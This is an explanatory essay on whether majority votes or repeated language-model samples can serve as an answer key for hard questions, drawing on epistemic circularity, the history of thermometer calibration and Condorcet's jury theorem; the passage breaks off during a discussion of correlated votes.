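# Whether a model or a consensus can supply the answer key for hard questions

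## What an answer key is and which questions lack one

An answer key is the list of correct answers that a marker uses to judge other answers right or wrong. A teacher marking arithmetic has one, either in the textbook or in their head. Companies also use answer keys to test and train language models, the AI systems that write text in reply to a question. But no key is available for many of the questions people most want answered. A tempting substitute is to ask many people, or one model many times, and treat the most common answer as correct. Whether and under what conditions this can work is an old problem in philosophy and statistics. It now matters in practice because AI developers want to test and train models on questions that have no key.

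### What a key does

An exam marker compares the candidate's answer with the listed one and decides whether the two match. Even this takes some judgement, since "a half", "0.5" and "50%" are the same answer. In *Composition, Not Conversation* (2026), a study of models that converse about images, two human annotators each read 400 conversations alongside a reference answer (the entry in the key) and decided whether the model's final answer meant the same thing. A partial answer counted as wrong. The annotators agreed on 97.5% of conversations. Eleven judge models, which are language models that mark the answers of other models, also voted on each conversation. Their majority verdict matched the human one 96.0% of the time, against 92.5% for the best single judge. Voting worked well here, but the judges were voting on whether an answer matched an existing key, so the result doesn't show whether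 voting can supply the key itself.

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions, usually with an answer key, that testers give to many AI models to compare their scores. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), the US standards agency NIST calls automated benchmarks a common measuring instrument, useful when an organisation is short of time or expertise but not suited to every purpose. In related work on the statistics of benchmark scores, NIST used results from 22 leading models on three benchmarks, including GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. A model's score on such a benchmark is the share of its answers that match the key, so a correct answer is marked wrong if the key has an error on that question.

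Training by reward, or reinforcement learning, puts the key to heavier use. The model produces an answer, a program scores it, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers so that high-scoring answers become more likely next time. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) gives the reward in its simplest form:

R(y, y\*) = 1 if y ≡ y\*, and 0 otherwise,

where y is the model's answer, y\* is the reference answer and ≡ means "is equivalent to". A mistake in the key does more harm here than in an exam, because the procedure then pushes the model towards the mistake. As *Soft-SVeRL* also notes, exact reference answers may be unavailable or insufficient, and that shortage is what makes a key derived from the model's own answers attractive.

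Some rewards need no list of answers because a program can check the work directly. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists algebra software and proof checkers for mathematics, test runs for computer code, database lookups for facts, and the final result for games. These are external checks, meaning that their results do not depend on the opinions or outputs being examined. They can still miss errors. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from training with such rewards, warns that a check a program can run is not the same as the goal. The *Guide* also acknowledges that code can pass a weak set of tests and still be wrong.

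### Asking a model the same question many times

A language model writes its answer in tokens, each a word or part of one. At every step the model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and a program picks one at random using those probabilities, which is called sampling. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains that sampling is why ChatGPT can give different results when someone asks it the same thing twice. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At 0 the program always picks the most likely token. Higher settings make it pick less likely tokens more often, and a single different token early on can lead to a very different answer.

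A researcher can therefore take a vote among repeated answers from one model. In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) collected 25 answers per question from each of five models, once at a temperature of 0.7 and again at 1.0. They avoided low temperatures because the answers would have been nearly identical. They also pooled the five models' answers into a single vote of 125. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) gives the usual names for the two methods. Self-consistency means sampling one model N times and taking the majority answer. Cross-model consensus means taking one answer from each of several independently trained models and choosing the majority answer.

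The same study compares both with an "oracle", which picks a correct answer whenever the pool contains one. The oracle needs the answer key to do this, and its score is the highest that any method of choosing from the pool could reach.

Sampling a model twenty-five times is not much like asking twenty-five people. When Denisov-Blanch and colleagues raised the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0, the most common answer changed in only 2.9% of cases, which suggests that the extra randomness mostly changed the wording of the answers rather than their substance.

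### Truth and the means of telling it

What makes an answer true is a different question from how anyone could tell that it is true. People often confuse the two, and much of the appeal of using agreement as an answer key comes from that confusion.

In *Philosophical Essays* (1910), the philosopher Bertrand Russell uses a library catalogue to distinguish a criterion from a meaning. We find out whether the library has a book by looking in the catalogue, which Russell calls a criterion. One property is a criterion of another when the same things have both, and it is a useful criterion when it is the easier of the two to detect. But someone who says that a book is in the library means that it is on a shelf somewhere, not that the catalogue lists it. Even if the catalogue were perfect, we could still conceive of a listed book being missing or a new book not being listed yet.

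Russell was arguing against the pragmatists William James and F. C. S. Schiller, who tied the truth of a belief to its usefulness, and he did not discuss polls there. His argument also applies to agreement. Agreement may be an excellent catalogue, and for some kinds of question it may even be free of errors, but somebody still has to establish that. According to Russell, we show that a property goes along with truth by finding the two together in many instances, "which requires that we should already know in many instances what things are true". A person who knows no right answers cannot make that comparison.

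A question can have a correct answer that nobody will ever find. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Coherence Theory of Truth* (1996) uses the example of how many sentences Jane Austen wrote on 17 November 1807. On the ordinary view, there is a correct number, even though nobody will ever know it. Some philosophers reject this view and hold that truth consists in fitting with a body of beliefs, which would rule out undiscoverable answers by definition. This is a minority position even among coherentists. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*, modern coherentists typically claim only that coherence justifies beliefs, not that it makes them true.

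### Which questions come with a check

Questions differ a good deal in what a doubter could do about a proposed answer.

Anyone who can add can check that 417 + 386 = 803, on paper or with a calculator. The check is quick, and its result does not depend on how many people believe the answer. An answer key for a page of sums is useful only because it saves the marker time.

An election question has no answer key until the votes are counted, and agreement between forecasters cannot replace the count. This delay makes such questions useful to researchers. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues wrote forecasting questions about events that happened after the models' training data ended but before the questions were written, so the researchers had the answers and the models could not have seen them.

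A diagnosis is harder for an outsider to check. Whether a shadow on a lung scan is a tumour is a specialised question: it has a definite answer and there are settled ways to find it, but only trained people can carry them out or judge whether someone else did so properly. A patient's practical check is to ask other doctors, so agreement between experts can seem like the only key available. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) gives an idea of the risk when the experts are language models. On three sets of medical exam questions, all eight candidate answers agreed in the first round for 55% to 59% of questions. Between 13.4% and 22.3% of those unanimous answers were wrong. Most were right, so a patient could reasonably follow them. But calculating those error rates required the exams' answer keys, and someone who has only the eight matching answers cannot tell whether they are right.

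Whether it is wrong to kill animals for food is a contested question. Informed people disagree about it and have no agreed way to settle it. One side may be right, but nobody can show that in a way the other side must accept, even by polling philosophers.

The answers alone don't always show whether a question is specialised or contested. In MT-Bench, a benchmark in which people judged which of two chatbot replies was better, the human experts agreed about 80% of the time. The other 20% could be mistakes, or cases in which neither reply was better. Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety*, points out that logic applied to the answers cannot decide between these explanations, or even establish that a test has a correct key. Establishing that requires knowledge of the subject.

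Agreement does settle some questions. The French word *pluie* means rain because French speakers use it for rain, and if they all started using it for snow, it would mean snow. For Russell, the answer to what a word means lies in the minds of the people who use it, so a good survey of speakers is close enough to an answer key. But agreement settles fewer questions than it seems to. In another of Russell's examples, a grocer points at some margarine and calls it butter. English speakers determine what "butter" means but not what is in the tub, so it would still be margarine even if every customer agreed with the grocer.

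### The problem stated exactly

Suppose several respondents, human or machine, answer the same list of questions, and we have only a table of who gave which answer. We don't already know the answer to any of the questions, we have no records of the respondents' past performance, and we can't look anything up. Can we recover the right answers from the table?

We can deduce very little from the table of answers alone. Ten yes-or-no questions have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible keys, and the table does not rule out any of them. If every respondent gives the same ten answers, they may all have full marks, or they may all have zero because the true key is the exact reverse. Disagreement is more informative. When two respondents differ on a yes-or-no question that has a right answer, one of them is wrong, so they cannot both have full marks, although the table does not show which one. Corrada-Emmanuel builds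 a formal method on this asymmetry. Disagreements can set off an alarm that somebody is performing below a required standard, but the method can never detect that respondents who agree are wrong.

One of Corrada-Emmanuel's worked cases shows how little the counts of a respondent's answers reveal about how many are correct. A single respondent sorts ten items into two classes, *a* and *b*, and chooses *a* four times and *b* six times. Before anyone sees these choices, there are 286 possible combinations of how many items truly belong to each class and how many of each the respondent gets right. Seeing the choices cuts that to 35, because anywhere from zero to four of the *a* choices and zero to six of the *b* choices may be correct (5 × 7 = 35). The respondent's total number correct can still be anything from 0 to 10.

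Choosing one key over another requires something besides the table, usually an assumption about the respondents. The most natural assumption concerns their competence, the probability that a given respondent gets a question of a given kind right. If respondents err independently, a large majority on a yes-or-no question is good evidence for its answer when competence is above one half, and for the opposite answer when competence is below one half. A traveller who gets the same directions to the station from ten strangers does well to follow them, but relies on a good deal of knowledge about strangers and stations that the directions don't contain.

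An experiment in *Verification Pulses and the Cost of Escaping Wrong Consensus* (2026) removes that background knowledge. The researchers made up operational records, such as the dispatch state of a warehouse, and picked each correct value at random from two possibilities, so a language model could not work out the correct value from anything it had learned in training. The external check was to read the source record. Agreement among any number of models could carry no information about the record unless at least one of their reports traced back to the source.

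A strong claim about the problem is that nobody can ever recover the right answers from a set of answers alone. A weaker claim is that this is possible, but only under assumptions that the answers cannot confirm. Writers easily slide from the weaker claim to the stronger one. The title of Denisov-Blanch and colleagues' paper sounds like the strong claim, but their general conclusion is that when errors are correlated, meaning that respondents tend to make the same mistakes, no rule that uses only the respondents' own signals can reliably tell a unanimous right answer from a unanimous wrong one. That leaves open what happens when errors are not correlated. The researchers also had to know which answers were wrong to find out that the models' errors were correlated.

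Both claims need testing against each way of deriving a key, and different evidence would refute each claim. A method that reliably derived the right key from answers alone, on some class of questions, would refute the strong claim. The weaker claim would still hold as long as people needed known answers to discover that the method was reliable. It would fail if the pattern of agreement among respondents could show how often each one is right without any further assumptions.

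## Why a source cannot vouch for itself

In 1785 the Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid remarked that if people doubted a man's honesty, it would be ridiculous to settle the question by asking him. An honest man and a liar would both claim to be honest. Marking a respondent's answers against a key made from those same answers raises a similar problem. Philosophers have argued about this problem since antiquity, and some, including Reid, have thought it also affects sources we have no choice but to trust.

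### Where to begin

The earliest surviving statement of the problem comes from Sextus Empiricus, a Greek sceptic who wrote around 200 AD. He argued that people disagree about what is true, so they need a criterion of truth, but they also disagree about the criterion. To settle that second dispute they would need a criterion they already accept, and they can't have one until they settle it. Sextus was attacking the Stoics, who held that some impressions are so clear that they guarantee their own truth.

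The American philosopher Roderick Chisholm restated this "problem of the criterion" in the twentieth century as two questions: what do we know, and how can we tell, in a particular case, whether we know? An answer to either would help with the other, but it isn't obvious which to answer first. Chisholm described three responses. A "methodist" starts from a rule, such as "believe your senses", and accepts whatever passes it. A "particularist" starts from particular things we plainly know, such as that we have two hands, and uses them to work out which rules are good. A sceptic says neither is entitled to its starting point. Chisholm was a particularist, and admitted that this begged the question.

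Someone who builds an answer key by declaring the majority answer correct is a methodist in Chisholm's sense. If a critic proposes using the second most common answer instead, the methodist can only reply that the majority rule seems more sensible. A particularist would take some questions whose answers nobody doubts, check how often the majority gets them right, and trust the majority to a similar degree on other questions. As Russell saw, this check requires some right answers from another source, such as the keys to the medical exams.

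### The fuel gauge

An obvious way to show that a source is reliable is to point to its track record. The philosopher William Alston (1986) explains the problem with doing this for eyesight in *Epistemic Circularity*. Suppose you see a goldfinch outside the kitchen window. If I look to check whether you are right, I am relying on eyesight too. A camera only postpones the problem, because somebody has to look at the photograph.

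Suppose I use my senses to check a large sample of my perceptual beliefs, find that 97% are true, and conclude that my senses are reliable. My argument doesn't use its conclusion as a premise, as "p, therefore p" does, but I had to trust my senses to get the premises. Alston calls this epistemic circularity. He calls a source "basic" if every otherwise convincing argument for its reliability has to use something learned from that source. Perception, memory and reasoning are plausible examples.

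A fuel gauge is not a basic source, because a driver can check the tank with a dipstick. In 2000 the philosopher Jonathan Vogel described a driver, Roxanne, who doesn't bother. Michael Titelbaum, in *Tell Me You Love Me*, goes through the case in detail. Roxanne's gauge happens to be reliable, but she has no reason to think either that it is or that it isn't. Each day she reasons as follows:

1. The gauge reads "full".
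2. So the tank is full.
3. So on this occasion the gauge is right.

After a few weeks she has recorded many occasions on which the gauge was right and none on which it was wrong. She concludes that it is reliable, without ever having looked in the tank. Philosophers call this bootstrapping. If the needle had been stuck at "full" the whole time, her record would have been just as perfect.

Vogel aimed the example at reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. On this theory, Roxanne is justified in the first step because her eyesight is reliable, and in the second because her gauge is reliable. The third follows from the other two by logic. Titelbaum shows that the example works even without the final generalisation from many days to all days, which a reliabilist might blame. If Roxanne knows that the gauge is either always right or always wrong, a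 single reading lets her conclude that it was right once, and therefore that it is always right. Similarly, the only possibilities for a set of unanimous answers to yes-or-no questions can be that all are right or all are wrong, and it would be very strange if reading the answers were enough to settle which.

Titelbaum argues that Roxanne has set up a "no-lose investigation". Before she starts, she has no justification for believing that the gauge is reliable, and she knows that nothing she does in the investigation will give her evidence that it is unreliable. If reliabilism is true and she knows it, she also knows that if the gauge is reliable, she will end up with a justified belief that it is.

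In a second example from the same paper, a king hears an unreliable rumour that a visiting jester is a ladies' man. He orders the jester to tell true stories of his conquests if he has any, and to invent convincing ones if he doesn't. The king will therefore hear stories of seduction whether or not the rumour is true. Even if every story is true, it would be absurd to say that the king now has good grounds for believing the rumour. Titelbaum connects this with Karl Popper's view that a theory can be tested only if it could fail the test.

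Vogel had doubted this diagnosis because the process by which I know that I am conscious could never lead me to conclude that I am not, yet nothing seems wrong with it. Titelbaum answers that I never start without grounds to believe that I am conscious and then acquire them through this process. Roxanne does start without grounds for trusting her gauge, so the comparison fails.

### Marking a source by its own answers

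In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein imagines a man who isn't sure when his train leaves and tries to check by picturing the timetable. If he has no way of checking the picture, it can't confirm his memory of the time. Wittgenstein compares this to buying several copies of the morning paper to make sure that what it says is true.

If a figure is smudged in one copy of a newspaper, another copy may show what the editor meant to print, but no number of copies will show whether the reporter got the story right. Similarly, sampling a language model repeatedly shows which answer it usually gives and which ones were accidents of sampling, but not whether the usual answer is correct.

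Suppose a developer asks a model 25 times for the capital of Australia, and it answers "Canberra" 22 times and "Sydney" three times. If the developer uses the majority answer as the key, the model scores 88%. A second model that answers "Sydney" 22 times and "Canberra" three times also scores 88% when marked against its own majority answer. The score measures how often a model repeats its most common answer. On a yes-or-no question, it can't fall below 13 out of 25, or 52%, even if that answer is wrong. With one sample per question, the score is always 100%, and the developer has exactly repeated Roxanne's procedure.

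A low score on this kind of marking is still informative, because a model that says "Canberra" 13 times and "Sydney" 12 times has given at least 12 wrong answers. But a consistently wrong model will pass, and consistent error is the main thing a developer would want to rule out before using the majority answers as a key or training the model on them.

### Knowledge without a certificate

Reliabilists have a good reply to much of this. A small child who sees a dog knows that there is a dog, although she has no opinion about whether eyesight is reliable. If she first had to establish that it was, she would know nothing about her surroundings, and neither would most adults. Altschul (2012), in *Entitlement, Justification, and the Bootstrapping Problem*, argues that this requirement over-intellectualises knowledge. Michael Bergmann, in *Externalist Responses to Skepticism*, describes the more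 general demand behind it, that a person must be aware of what supports a belief before the belief can be justified. Externalists such as Bergmann reject that demand. On a reliabilist version of their view, Roxanne does know each morning how much fuel she has, because her gauge works.

Alston goes further and argues that even the circular argument from a track record can justify its conclusion. The argument needs justified premises, and if seeing a tree is normally enough to justify my belief that a tree is there, I can have those premises without first showing that eyesight is reliable. Alston argues that requiring more would start a regress. Suppose I also needed a justified belief that seeing things leads to true beliefs. We could then ask for a justified belief that seeing plus that extra belief leads to true beliefs, and so on without end. At some point we have to accept that a condition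 is enough by itself, and Alston sees no reason not to do so at the start.

But this seems to permit Roxanne's reasoning as well. According to Altschul, reliabilists can avoid over-intellectualising only by treating bootstrapping as harmless. Titelbaum cites James Van Cleve's argument that any theory which blocks bootstrapping leads to scepticism, then looks for theories that avoid both problems. One option is to deny that we are always justified in believing what follows from our justified beliefs. Another is Crispin Wright's view that we are entitled to trust a few fundamental sources, such as perception, without evidence, but need evidence to trust a fuel gauge. Wright's view has the advantage of explaining why Roxanne ought to use the dipstick but need not first prove that she can see.

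But even if the reliabilists are right, they haven't supplied an answer key. They say that a person who trusts a source can gain knowledge *if* the source is reliable. Suppose two students learn pharmacology from different language models, only one of which is reliable. The student with the reliable model gains knowledge and the other picks up errors, but neither can find out which student they are by asking their own model more questions and checking whether its answers agree. An examiner choosing between the two models' answers needs to know which model is reliable, and reliabilism leaves that open. Alston similarly concedes that an epistemically circular argument can't rationally persuade a person who really doubts the source.

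Reid's reply starts from the fact that every basic source is in this position. Nobody can show that perception, memory or reasoning is reliable without at some stage using premises that came from it (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Epistemic Circularity*). Reid thought it arbitrary for a sceptic to trust reason while doubting perception, since both came "out of the same shop". Alston adds that any attempt to justify all our beliefs, along with everything we use to justify them, soon runs into a plain logical circle. External checks have the same problem, since somebody still has to read the calculator's display. If we refused every answer key that rested on an uncertified source, we would have no answer keys.

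That is a strong argument against demanding a guarantee for everything at once, but a poor one for trusting a particular model or majority. A fuel gauge isn't a basic source, and neither is a language model's opinion about the right dose of a drug, because researchers can compare that opinion with the results of clinical trials. The trials rely on perception too, but the patients' recovery doesn't depend on what the model said. Alston himself concludes that we show some sources to be reliable by relying on others, which Roxanne fails to do. The argument has more force where there seems to be no independent way to check a source. Some philosophers think this is true of moral judgements, and look for coherence instead.

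### How thermometers got their scale

The history of the thermometer is probably the best example of people building a standard when they had no earlier one to check it against. Hasok Chang, a historian and philosopher of science at Cambridge, tells it in his 2004 book *Inventing Temperature*. He explains the puzzle that started the work in an episode of The HPS Podcast, *Hasok Chang on 'Epistemic Iteration'*. A mercury thermometer is accurate only if mercury expands evenly as it gets hotter. To test this, we would have to plot the volume of mercury against the true temperature, which requires a thermometer we already trust. We could also work out how mercury expands from a good enough theory of heat, but physicists couldn't establish one without thermometers.

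People began with their own sense of hot and cold. Then they noticed that liquid in a glass tube rises when things feel warmer and falls when they feel cooler. A tube like this, called a thermoscope, has no numbers and can only show which of two things is hotter. People trusted it because it mostly matched what they felt, but it soon gave them reason to correct their feelings. If you hold one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then put both in lukewarm water, it feels cold to the first hand and warm to the second, but the thermoscope gives a single reading.

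To put numbers on the tube, makers needed fixed points, meaning events that always happen at the same temperature. *Inventing Temperature*, a set of New York University lecture notes that follows Chang's book, lists some early candidates, including melting butter, the heat of human blood and the cellars of the Paris Observatory. A thermoscope was good enough to compare them, since it showed whether the liquid returned to the same mark.

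Boiling water became a popular fixed point, but its temperature varied more than people had hoped. Investigators could allow for the effect of air pressure by choosing a standard pressure, but the temperature also depended on the vessel. Joseph-Louis Gay-Lussac found in 1812 that water boiled at 100.000°C in metal but at 101.232°C in glass. The Genevan natural philosopher Jean-André De Luc suspected that dissolved air was making water boil at too low a temperature, and spent four weeks shaking a flask to get the air out. The water then didn't boil until 112.2°C, and later experimenters got it to 200°C.

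The English scientist Henry Cavendish recommended putting the thermometer in the steam rather than the boiling water. In 1842 François Marcet confirmed that when water was boiling at over 105°C, the steam was only a few tenths of a degree above 100°C. In the 1880s John Aitken found that steam can cool below its usual temperature without condensing if the air has no dust in it, so the method worked partly by luck, because ordinary air is nearly always dusty. Scientists could choose a fixed point by agreement, but they had to heat water to find out whether its temperature was really fixed.

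The fixed points also didn't settle how thermometers should read between them. Different thermometers matched at 0 and 100 because their makers had marked them that way, but they disagreed in between. NYU gives an example in which a mercury thermometer reads 50, an alcohol thermometer 44 and a water thermometer 26. De Luc tried to settle which liquid was right by mixing hot and cold water in known proportions and calculating the temperature of the mixture. An even mixture should have read 40 on his 80-degree scale, and mercury came closest with 38.6. But the calculation assumed that a given amount of heat always warms water by the same amount. John Dalton thought this made the calculated temperatures too low, while René-Just Haüy's theory implied they were too high, and nobody could settle the argument without a trustworthy thermometer.

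The French scientist Henri Victor Regnault found a way to test thermometers without relying on the theory. If a type of thermometer gives true temperatures, all thermometers of that type must at least give the same reading in the same conditions. In 1847, he published results showing that mercury thermometers fail this test at high temperatures, because the glass expands too and different kinds of glass expand differently. When an air thermometer read 350°C, a mercury thermometer in ordinary glass read 354°C and one in crystal read 360.5°C. Regnault then compared two air thermometers filled to different pressures. Between 0°C and about 340°C, they never differed by more than 0.3°C.

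This resembles marking a source by its own answers, and part of it only tests consistency. Regnault had to assume that a thing can't have two temperatures at once. Chang calls this the principle of single value and thinks neither logic nor experience can prove it. It is like the assumption that a yes-or-no question has only one right answer.

Regnault's thermometers were separate objects, deliberately built differently, and each responded to the heat around it. They could have given different readings, as the mercury ones did. If Regnault had taken one set of readings and copied them into a second column, the columns would have agreed perfectly, but that agreement would have been no evidence that the readings were right. Repeated samples from one language model are closer to the copied column, because they all come from the same stored numbers. Unless the model can look something up, none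 of the samples involves a new measurement of the thing in question.

Regnault had shown that air thermometers were consistent, but not that they were correct. Air might still have expanded unevenly, giving every air thermometer the same error. His test also could not have decided between two types of thermometer that were each consistent but disagreed with each other. That was a real possibility, since a thermometer filled with sulphuric acid gas read about 3°C lower than an air thermometer at around 320°C. As Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* (2026) points out, Regnault could always have varied something else, so he had no final proof and at some stage had to judge that the agreement was good enough.

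Better grounds came later, when William Thomson, the future Lord Kelvin, used the theory of heat engines to define temperature independently of the behaviour of any particular substance. Thomson and James Joule then showed by experiment that Regnault's air thermometers agreed with this scale for practical purposes, according to *On a Practical Constant-Volume Air Thermometer*. Small corrections continued into the twentieth century. *Why be concerned about how an instrument is calibrated?* records that 800°C on the international scale of 1927 became 800.4°C on the scale of 1948.

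Chang calls this process epistemic iteration. Scientists start from a standard that may be faulty, use it to learn something, and then correct the standard. The process doesn't always work, and Chang mentions alchemy as a starting point that led to a dead end. Chang judges success by whether the new standard is more consistent or more precise than the old one, or works over a wider range. Closeness to the truth can't be the test, because nobody can find out the true temperature independently of all measurement.

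Isaac (2019), in *Epistemic Loops and Measurement Realism*, accepts most of this history but thinks Chang gives up too much. Isaac's main evidence is that very different methods often produce the same number. In the early twentieth century, Jean Perrin calculated Avogadro's constant, the number of particles in a standard amount of a substance, from the jittering of tiny grains in a liquid. Robert Millikan's measurements of the electric charge on oil drops led to a similar figure, and in that experiment the jittering was only a nuisance. Both methods relied on the assumption that matter is made of particles, so their agreement could not establish that it is. But neither method relied on a prior value for the number, and Isaac argues that the results would not have matched unless the number reflected something in the world.

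Agreement of this kind can be strong evidence even when every method is open to doubt. In the eighteenth century, the potter Josiah Wedgwood measured the heat of kilns by how much pieces of clay shrank in them. Critics used other methods, such as timing how long a hot object took to cool or measuring the expansion of air. NYU quotes Chang's verdict that each rival standard was as poorly established as Wedgwood's, and that "their main strength was in their agreement with each other". That agreement was good evidence because an error in the assumed law of cooling would not also have changed how air expands. A second batch of Wedgwood's clay pieces would have supported his scale much less, however well it matched the first.

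## Counting votes: when a majority is right and when it is surely wrong

In 1785, the French mathematician and philosopher Condorcet worked out how far people can trust a majority. His jury theorem is the main mathematical argument for using the majority answer as an answer key. It is also an argument against doing so. When voters choose independently between two answers and each is slightly less than 50% likely to be right, instead of slightly more, the majority of a large enough group is almost certain to be wrong.

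### Condorcet's theorem

Suppose a group votes on a yes-or-no question whose right answer doesn't depend on the vote. Each voter has the same probability *p* of being right, where *p* is above one half, and the voters make their mistakes independently. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), the probability that the majority is right then rises with the number of voters (counting only odd numbers, to avoid ties) and approaches 1.

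Take three voters who are each right 55% of the time. All three are right with probability 0.55³, or about 0.17, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.55² × 0.45, or about 0.41. So the majority is right about 57% of the time, slightly more often than one voter alone. For any odd number *n*, the probability is

P(majority right) = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = (n + 1)/2 to n,

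where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* voters out of *n*. With 101 voters it comes to about 84%, and with 1,001 voters to about 99.9%.

The votes behave like tosses of a coin that comes up right 55% of the time. With 101 votes, we expect 55 or 56 to be right, but the number typically varies by about five, so a wrong majority isn't unusual. With 10,001 votes, we expect about 5,500 to be right, and the number typically varies by only about 50, so a wrong majority would require a shortfall of about 500, ten times the typical variation. The expected lead grows in proportion to the number of voters, while chance variation grows only with the square root of that number.

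With more than two possible answers, voters can be even less accurate and the group can still be right. The philosophers Christian List and Robert Goodin proved in 2001 that the most common answer is almost certain to be right in a large enough group, provided each voter is more likely to choose the right answer than any particular wrong one. For example, if each voter has a 30% chance of choosing the right answer and at most a 25% chance of choosing any particular wrong one, the right answer will almost certainly win once the group is large enough. But if voters have a 35% chance of choosing the same wrong answer, that answer will almost certainly win instead.

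The assumption of equal competence matters too. If an expert who is right 90% of the time votes with two people who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right only about 79% of the time. Letting the expert decide would be better, but we would first need to identify the expert, for example from a track record on questions with known answers.

### Below one half

If each of the 101 voters is right only 45% of the time, the majority is right about 16% of the time. With 1,001 voters, it is right less than 0.1% of the time. The calculation is the same as before, but each voter is now more likely to be wrong than right.

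Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, give both halves of this result for repeated answers from a language model. If the model answers a yes-or-no question correctly with probability at least ½ + γ, the majority of *m* independent samples is wrong with probability at most e^(−2mγ²). If the model is correct with probability at most ½ − γ, the same bound applies to the probability that the majority is *right*. With 250 samples and γ = 0.1, the bound is about 0.7%, so the majority is almost certainly right when the model is right 60% of the time and almost certainly wrong when it is right 40% of the time. More samples make the vote more likely to match the population majority, the answer that would win with unlimited samples, but they can't correct that answer if it is wrong.

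We can't tell from the vote count alone whether the majority is right. Suppose 101 people vote 56 to 45 for "yes". If the right answer is "yes" and each person has a 0.55 chance of being right, each votes "yes" with probability 0.55. If the right answer is "no" and each person has a 0.45 chance of being right, each again votes "yes" with probability 0.55. Every split is equally likely in both cases, so even a vote of 101 to 0 would give us no reason to prefer one explanation. We can only choose between them if we know something else about the voters or the question.

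Even people who are usually right commonly have a less than even chance of answering particular questions correctly. Most people in some surveys have wrongly said that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, as Hosseini, Mandal and colleagues (2026) note in *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a more general problem with "incredible truths", correct answers so specific or unlikely that people rarely accept them. Suppose one patient in a hundred has a rare disease, and doctors recognise 99% of healthy patients as healthy but only 30% of sick patients as sick. Each doctor is right about 98% of the time. But if 101 of these doctors vote on each patient and err independently, the majority will miss almost every sick patient.

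### Independence given the truth

Competent voters are rarely independent in the everyday sense. If I learn that one competent juror thinks the defendant is guilty, I should think it more likely that he is guilty, and therefore more likely that the next juror thinks so too. This kind of agreement makes votes useful.

The usual version of Condorcet's theorem requires the votes to be independent *given the truth*: if I already know the defendant is guilty, learning one juror's vote doesn't help me predict another's. *Independent Opinions?* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2013) shows how easily this condition fails, even when no juror influences another. Suppose sunny weather makes jurors more lenient. Even if I know the defendant is innocent, one juror's vote to acquit is evidence that the day is sunny, and therefore that the other jurors will acquit. A secret ballot stops jurors from copying each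 other, but it doesn't remove the dependence caused by the weather.

Statisticians call a factor that affects several votes a common cause. Dietrich and Spiekermann rely on the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's principle that if two things don't affect each other, any correlation between them disappears once we account for all their common causes. For voters, these causes include the language they think in, the methods they learned, and above all the evidence they have seen.

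### What a large crowd converges on

Dietrich and List (2002), in *A Model of Jury Decisions Where All Jurors Have the Same Evidence*, imagine that the wind blows an innocent person's hair to the scene of a crime. All the jurors hear about the same hair, so a bigger jury would add more opinions about it but no more evidence.

In Dietrich and List's model, the truth affects the votes only through the evidence. Any body of evidence has an ideal interpretation, which is the verdict the best possible interpreter would reach. Each juror has a better than even chance of reaching that verdict, and the jurors' votes are independent given the evidence. As the jury grows, the majority becomes almost certain to reach the ideal interpretation, so the probability that its verdict is correct approaches the probability that the evidence isn't misleading.

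Suppose the evidence points the right way in 90% of trials, and each juror interprets it as the ideal interpreter would 70% of the time. One juror is right in 66% of trials, including a few where the evidence is misleading and the juror misreads it. A majority of 11 jurors is right in about 84%, a majority of 101 in about 90%, and a majority of a million still in only 90%. In the published version, Dietrich and List (2004) add that, if the standard of proof is strict, even an unlimited jury may be unable to establish guilt beyond reasonable doubt, because the votes can at most show what the evidence supports, and the evidence may be too weak.

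Taking every common cause into account doesn't rescue Condorcet's theorem, because the assumption about competence then fails. Jurors may be right in most trials, but not in most of those where convincing witnesses lie. Dietrich and Spiekermann therefore revise the theorem to allow for both kinds of case. They define a problem as the true answer together with everything that affects the voters jointly. On an "easy" problem each voter is right with probability *p*, above one half, and on a "hard" problem with probability 1 − *p*. As the group grows, the probability that its majority is right approaches the share of problems that are easy.

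With *p* at 0.55 and 80% of problems easy, one voter is right 53% of the time, 101 voters are right about 71% of the time, and an unlimited crowd is right 80% of the time. If only 40% of problems are easy, accuracy falls from 49% for one voter to about 43% for 101 voters and 40% for an unlimited crowd. The evidence and circumstances that voters share determine the answer an unlimited crowd reaches.

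*Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2013) concludes that large crowds are fallible but better than small groups. This conclusion requires that voters' competence, their chance of being right on a given problem, exceed one half by any given amount at least as often as it falls short by the same amount. If voters are very good at easy problems and only slightly misled by hard ones, a crowd can do worse than one person. Suppose 60% of problems are easy, and each voter gets 90% of the easy ones and 45% of the hard ones right. A single voter is right 72% of the time, but a huge crowd is right only 60% of the time, because its majority gets almost all the hard problems wrong.

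Dietrich and Spiekermann defend the assumption that most problems are easy by pointing out that a voter who noticed she was usually wrong could start giving the opposite answer and usually be right. This argument is convincing for weather forecasts, because she would soon see whether it rained. But she would never notice her failures on questions without an external check, which are the questions for which we hoped to use the crowd as an answer key.

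### How many votes there really are

One way to see the cost of common causes is to work out how many independent votes a group of correlated votes is worth. Score each voter 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let *r* be the correlation between any two voters' scores. It is 0 if the voters are right and wrong independently, and 1 if they are always right or wrong together. The effective number of votes is

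n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

The formula comes from comparing variances. Among *n* independent voters, the share who are right has variance p(1 − p)/n. If every pair of voters has correlation *r*, that variance is multiplied by 1 + (n − 1)r. The formula gives the smaller number of independent voters that would have the same variance.

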